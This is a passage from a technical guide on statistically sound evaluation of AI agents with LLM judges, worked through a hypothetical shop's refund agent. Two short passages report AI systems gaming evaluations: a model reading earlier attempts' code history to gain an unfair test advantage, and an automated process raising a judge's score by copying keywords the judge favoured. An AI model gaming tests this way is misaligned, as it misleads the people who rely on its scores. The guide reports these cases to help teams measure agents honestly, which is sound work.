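Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. In biology, the difference was clearly not zero, so these checks would have shown that sharing the calibration was unsafe. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a confident lead when the models were almost tied. A shared calibration can therefore be unsafe even when the checks find no problem. The checks also need labels for every model, so sharing saves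 much less labeling.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

Maximum likelihood is another way to combine human and judge labels. It finds the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. For two-label verdicts and large samples, it is as precise as PPI++. But with few labels, the best fit can include implausible error rates for the judge.

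*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with constrained maximum likelihood, which restricts the error rates to ranges calculated from the labeled data. These ranges are 75% credible intervals, which have a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. The shop's 200 labels would limit sensitivity to about 0.86–0.92 and specificity to about 0.63–0.76. The ranges will sometimes exclude the true value and bias the estimate, but they also make the estimate vary less from one sample to another. They narrow as the team adds labels.

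In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model outputs, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. A second version, which groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group, reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, making a typical error about 16% smaller. Both versions did best when labels were scarce. The theory covers error rates fixed at a single value and doesn't yet account for using the same labels both to set the ranges and to fit the estimate.

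Like PPI++, the method assumes that the labeled and unlabeled outputs come from the same version of the application. If the shop took the specificity range from version A but the judge's true specificity on version B was 0.50, the constraint would prevent the estimate from reaching the correct value.

### Faulty labels and weak judges

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If they aren't, the measured error rates only measure how often the judge disagrees with the staff, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. In the earlier example of a perfect judge and staff who mislabel 5% of replies, the judge's raw pass rate of 70% is correct, but the Rogan-Gladen formula changes it to 68%. If the team knows how often the staff make each kind of mistake, and those mistakes are independent of the judge's, it can correct for them too, but the extra estimated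 error rates add uncertainty.

The team should also calculate an interval for J before dividing by it. The shop's J of 0.60 has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.73, which is wide but well above zero. In Fiedler's biology test, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge might have been worse than guessing. With Gemma's own labels, the Rogan-Gladen interval for its accuracy ran from 0% to 100%. The correction is useless when the interval is that wide, and the team should rely on the human labels or find a better judge.

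Sometimes a new version has no labels yet. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only when the calibration data cover the agent in question and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values. If the shop believes the judge's sensitivity on version B is still 0.90 but its specificity could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70, the observed 78% puts B's accuracy between 70% and 80%, before allowing for sampling error. Version A's estimate is 70%, so B's improvement could be anywhere from 0 to 10 points. Labeling a random sample of B's replies would narrow that range, but running the same judge on more of them would not.

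## Comparing two versions of an agent

Version B passes 156 of the shop's 200 test cases and version A passes 144. The team can credit that gap to B's new instructions only if nothing else differed between the two experiments.

### Keeping everything else the same

Both versions need the same test cases, tools, limits and evaluator versions. If version B has new instructions and also runs on a newer model, the result reflects the combined effect of both changes. Alternating between the versions, instead of running A in the morning and B in the afternoon, keeps an outage at the payment service from affecting only one of them.

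Giving each run a fresh copy of the database also prevents a credit issued in A's run from making B's payment look like a duplicate. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history from earlier attempts.

The team also needs a rule for runs that hit a limit. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra second with 63.7%. The researchers discarded and repeated any run that reached a step or output limit. They list 27 such runs for Opus and none for Astra. Counting those 27 as zeros would have lowered Opus to about 64%, level with Astra, though some of them might have earned partial credit. A customer whose agent runs out of steps gets no answer, so the shop should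 count such runs as failures.

Before running anything, the team should write down its main measure, the smallest gain worth a release, and the number of tasks it will run. The shop picks the correctness judge's pass rate. If it waited to see the results of all five evaluators, it could probably find one on which B scores higher.

### The 40 tasks that decide it

Sorting the 200 tasks by both verdicts gives this table:

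| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 130 | 14 | 144 |
| A fails | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The 160 tasks on which the versions agree cancel out, so B's gain is (26 − 14) ÷ 200, or 6 points. To get an interval, the team gives each task a difference: +1 if only B passes, −1 if only A passes, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these differences is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

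variance = 40/200 − 0.06² = 0.196

standard error = √(0.196 ÷ 200) = 0.031

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.1 to 12.1 points.

An unpaired calculation ignores which tasks each version passed and adds the two versions' separate variances, 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.373. Its interval runs from about −2.5 to 14.5 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing because some questions are hard for any model, and subtracting scores question by question removes that shared difficulty. Without pairing, the shop would need 1.9 times as many tasks for the same precision. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median ratio of 2.15 for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard.

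McNemar's test asks how surprising the 26-to-14 split would be if the versions were equally good. Each of the 40 changed tasks would then be as likely to favor A as B, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (ways to choose 14 or fewer tasks out of 40) ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 0.08

This is the exact form of the test. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact form only when fewer than 25 tasks changed, and an approximation otherwise. The approximation also gives 0.08 here.

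The p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it would be 0.04 if B had won one of A's 14 tasks, so the threshold alone is a poor basis for the decision. The versions could still be equally good, but B is unlikely to be much worse. If the team starts with no view about how the 40 tasks would split, the probability that B is better is about 97%. None of these figures accounts for the possibility that the judge errs more on one version than on the other.

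If B costs no more than A and the shop can switch back within minutes, it is reasonable to give B to a small share of customers. If B is much more expensive or hard to undo, the shop should run more tasks first. It should not announce a 6-point improvement in either case.

### How many tasks are enough

An inconclusive result was always likely with 200 tasks. Even if B's true gain is exactly 6 points, a test of this size reaches the 0.05 threshold only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain, Miller's formula gives

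tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences ÷ gain²

The shop needs about 430 tasks to detect a 6-point gain and about 1,700 to detect a 3-point one. Anthropic suggests starting with only 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. With 50 tasks like the shop's, the smallest detectable gain would be about 18 points, so that advice suits a new agent better than a mature one.

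If the shop adds tasks because the first test gave a p-value of 0.08, then tests the old and new tasks together, it raises the chance of a false alarm, as repeated checks for drift do. When the two versions perform equally well, testing at 0.05 after 200 tasks and again after 400 will show a false difference about 8% of the time. It's cleaner to test the new tasks separately.

### Related tasks and small samples

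These formulas assume that the tasks are independent. If the team wrote four wordings of each of 50 situations, they aren't, because an agent that misreads one wording will often misread the other three. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such groups. A task's deviation is its difference minus the average difference, and the method adds up the deviations within each group before squaring:

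standard error = √(sum over groups of (sum of the group's deviations)²) ÷ number of tasks

When deviations within a group are in the same direction, they add up and make the error larger. If the four wordings nearly always changed together, the shop's margin would almost double, from 6 points to about 12. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

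The formulas also assume that averages follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this assumption fails on small datasets. In the paper's simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Clustered and paired intervals were also too narrow. If an agent passes all 20 tasks, the standard formula gives 100% with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

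Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals for a single pass rate and Bayesian intervals for comparisons. Their main simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that it assumes. Under other distributions, it generally did no worse than the standard formula. The shop's 200 tasks are a borderline case. The bell-curve interval corresponds to a p-value of 0.056, and the exact test gives 0.08. Exact tests are somewhat cautious, so the best p-value is probably between the two.

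### Running each task more than once

An agent can score very differently on the same task from one run to the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

Average scores vary less, but still enough to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help. In one pair of runs at that setting, the first 93 tokens were identical, but one run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

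A lower temperature can also change the agent under test. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and suggests running each task several times instead. For n tasks with K runs each,

variance of the average = (task variance + run variance ÷ K) ÷ n

Task variance measures how much the tasks' true success rates differ from one another. Run variance measures how much a task's result changes between runs, averaged over the tasks. Suppose a version always passes 130 of the 200 tasks, always fails 30, and passes the other 40 half the time. Its task variance is 0.1375 and its run variance is 0.05. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the run variance.

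Repeats help more in a paired comparison, where much of the task variance cancels out. If both versions have a run variance of 0.05, the two together make up 0.10 of the 0.196 in the worked example. These are the resulting 95% margins, in points:

| Design | Runs per version | One version's pass rate | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 200 tasks, 4 runs each | 800 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
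| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 800 tasks, 1 run each | 800 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

With four runs per task and the same 6-point gain, the interval would run from 1.2 to 10.8 and exclude zero. Running new tasks instead of repeating old ones would add more precision for the same number of runs, but each new task needs a reference answer. The team should average each task's four results and treat the average as one observation, because the 800 results come from only 200 tasks and aren't independent.

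Some published margins cover only the noise between runs. In Vrdoljak and colleagues' results, such margins were 0.4 to 1.9 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 points for margins that also allowed for the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate that nine runs per agent can detect a 2-point improvement likewise applies to a fixed set of 500 tasks. The shop wants to know how B will handle next month's requests, so it needs the wider margin.

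Run variance differs between agents, so the shop should measure it for its own agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks. In the example, it is 0.1375 ÷ 0.1875, or 0.73. The paper found that stability varied with task difficulty and the model.

Some of the noise comes from the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports that two agents' success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points across three full repeats. Rerunning only the judge on stored trajectories from the same two models gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79. Three repeats give only rough estimates, but a team that sees unstable scores should regrade one set of runs before blaming the agent.

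### One success or success every time

Repeated runs also make it possible to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and its runs are independent, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

A coding team that can test five patches and keep the one that works may care most about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The shop can't try a customer's refund several times and keep the best result, so it should look at pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

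The 41% applies to a single task. Across a dataset with an average pass rate of 80%, the share of tasks that pass all four runs could be as low as 41%, if every task is equally hard, or as high as 80%, if the agent always passes the same tasks. Real agents fall in between. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved 0.5% in all five.

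To estimate pass^k from more than k runs, the team calculates the share of possible k-run selections that contain no failure. If an agent passed a task in 8 of 10 runs, 70 of the 210 ways to pick four runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the observed 80% pass rate to the fourth power gives 41%, but this method overestimates pass^k on average.

Counting the tasks on which an agent earns full credit at least once can rank agents differently from counting those on which it earns full credit every time. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 of Vrdoljak and colleagues' tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus.

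### Why an accurate judge can pick the wrong version

Suppose 70% of version A's replies and 80% of version B's are correct. One judge mislabels 20% of the correct replies and 20% of the incorrect ones from each version, so it scores A at 62% and B at 68%. A second judge makes no mistakes on B but passes enough of A's incorrect replies to raise A's score to 82%. The second judge labels about 94% of all replies correctly, compared with 80% for the first, but it ranks A above B.

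*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 48 judges rank systems. Ten language models, each used with four prompt formats, made up 40 of the judges. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to score responses. The judges graded 63 systems' answers to 500 requests. The paper compared the resulting rankings with one from human votes on Chatbot Arena, using Kendall's τ, the share of system pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. The best judge reached 0.83, so it ordered about one pair in 12 differently from the human ranking. Judges that were better at assessing individual responses on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems.

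Bias for or against particular systems explains part of the gap. Most judges overrated the model Athene-70B, often ranking it first. People ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied less from system to system produced better rankings.

Many judges also exaggerated differences. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Judges that did this generally ranked systems better, perhaps because larger gaps are easier to detect, but a team can't use the size of the gap to tell how strongly people would prefer one system.

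A high τ over 63 varied systems is weak evidence that a judge can rank two similar ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding weak and strong systems to a test raises the correlation even if the judge can't tell the best few apart. The shop's A and B differ only in their instructions, so they are harder to rank than a varied set.

Newer judges haven't solved the problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare pairs of answers from nine systems in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests with known human votes. They had predicted a median τ above 0.8 and found 0.67. People clearly preferred one system in 23 pairs:

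| Judge | τ with human ranking | Clear verdicts | Verdicts matching people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

Haiku's kappa with individual votes was only 0.27, so a judge can rank systems well even if it often disagrees with people about single answers. Collecting more verdicts didn't solve the problem for the other judges. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Opus still didn't settle on the human choice for 8 of the 23 pairs. Adding a judge from another provider helped only when one of the two judges was Luna, and then the two agreed on a winner in just 8 cases.

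These votes record what people like, not whether a refund is allowed, but the shop can still make the same check. Its staff can label both versions' replies to about 100 tasks, then see whether the judge's gap between the versions has the same sign and roughly the same size as the gap in their own labels.

### Several measures, cost and speed

The shop has five evaluators, and five independent tests at 0.05 produce at least one false difference 23% of the time. The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) applies to McNemar's test, limits that chance to 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.4, the first two count as differences, but the third doesn't because it is above 0.05 ÷ 3, or 0.0167.

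Some measures are there to catch harm, and for those a non-significant difference is little evidence that B is no worse than A. Suppose B's helpfulness is 1 point lower than A's, with an interval from −7 to +5. The difference isn't significant, but the data are consistent with a 7-point loss. The team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, say 3 points, and require the whole interval to stay above −3.

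A percentage alone is not enough to compare versions on rare, serious faults. If neither version makes a double payment in 200 runs, the true rate for either could still be as high as 1.5%. A developer should review every double payment, regardless of how the averages compare.

Cost and time belong in the same table. If A costs 4 cents per request and B costs 9, B's 12 extra correct replies add $10 to the cost of 200 requests, or 83 cents each. That is cheap if each one prevents a forbidden $40 refund, but less attractive if most of them only correct a date. For speed, the time taken by the slowest 5% of replies is more useful to the shop than the average, because the customers waiting for those replies are the ones who give up. Agents with similar scores can differ greatly in the steps and time they need. On Vrdoljak and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 33 steps and 36 minutes,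 while Opus needed 160 steps and 80 minutes. Opus scored 3.6 points higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Reading the tasks whose verdict changed

Before the shop acts on the 26-to-14 split, someone should read those 40 pairs of trajectories, ideally without knowing which version is which. Running each task a few more times separates lasting differences from luck. If 40 tasks are toss-ups, two runs of the same version will disagree on about 20 of them. The review might find this:

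| Cause of the difference | Only A passed | Only B passed |
|---|---|---|
| One version handles the request better every time | 9 | 15 |
| Either version can pass or fail | 3 | 7 |
| The judge was wrong | 2 | 2 |
| The test setup was faulty | 0 | 2 |

Suppose seven of the nine lasting losses are two-item orders where B offers credit for both items although the customer is returning only one. Then B has a new fault that the 6-point average didn't show, and the team can probably fix it with one more instruction.

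Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a comparison distorted by a defect in the test software. A newer model had scored much better than its predecessor, and an Anthropic employee was about to report the gain to the company's researchers. The trajectories showed that the new model tended to limit the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid the defect. After he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

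The reviewer should also read a random sample of the unchanged tasks, as in any review of a judge's errors, because the 15-to-9 split in the table isn't a corrected estimate of the gain. The extra reading is manageable for the shop, whose runs take about six steps, but each transcript in the AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* contains the equivalent of dozens of pages.

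### Choosing repeatedly with the same judge

After the review, the team edits B, runs the 200 tasks again and keeps the edit if the judge passes more replies. When the team repeats this, some of the gains are due to luck, as they are when it picks the best of 20 judge prompts. Testing on a new set of tasks would show this.

If a judge wrongly rewards some behavior, testing the agent on new tasks won't reveal the error, because the same judge will reward that behavior there too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process that repeatedly revised an agent to raise a judge's score. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the process had found that copying keywords the judge responded to was easier than making the agent more precise. When the researchers then tried to improve a judge by refining its prompt, they fitted it to a subset of ten cases rather than to human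 judgment in general.

The effect is stronger when the judge is part of the agent. Suppose a new version of the agent runs the correctness judge on every draft and writes another until one passes. That judge will then pass 100% of the final replies. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and drafts that are correct 70% of the time, only 87.5% of those replies would be correct, even if each new draft were as likely to be correct as the first. The judge's pass rate would rise by 28 points, while the share of correct replies would rise by 17.5. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives an extreme example from document search. If the top 20 results of a keyword-ranking method define which documents are relevant, that method gets a perfect score.

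A second judge from another provider will reveal some of the first judge's quirks, but not the ones they share. The shop should therefore keep a set of tasks that nobody uses while editing, run it only for release decisions, and have its staff label a sample of both versions' replies each time. If the pass rate has risen by 10 points since the last release according to the judge but by 2 according to the staff, the edits have mostly fitted the agent's replies to the judge's quirks.
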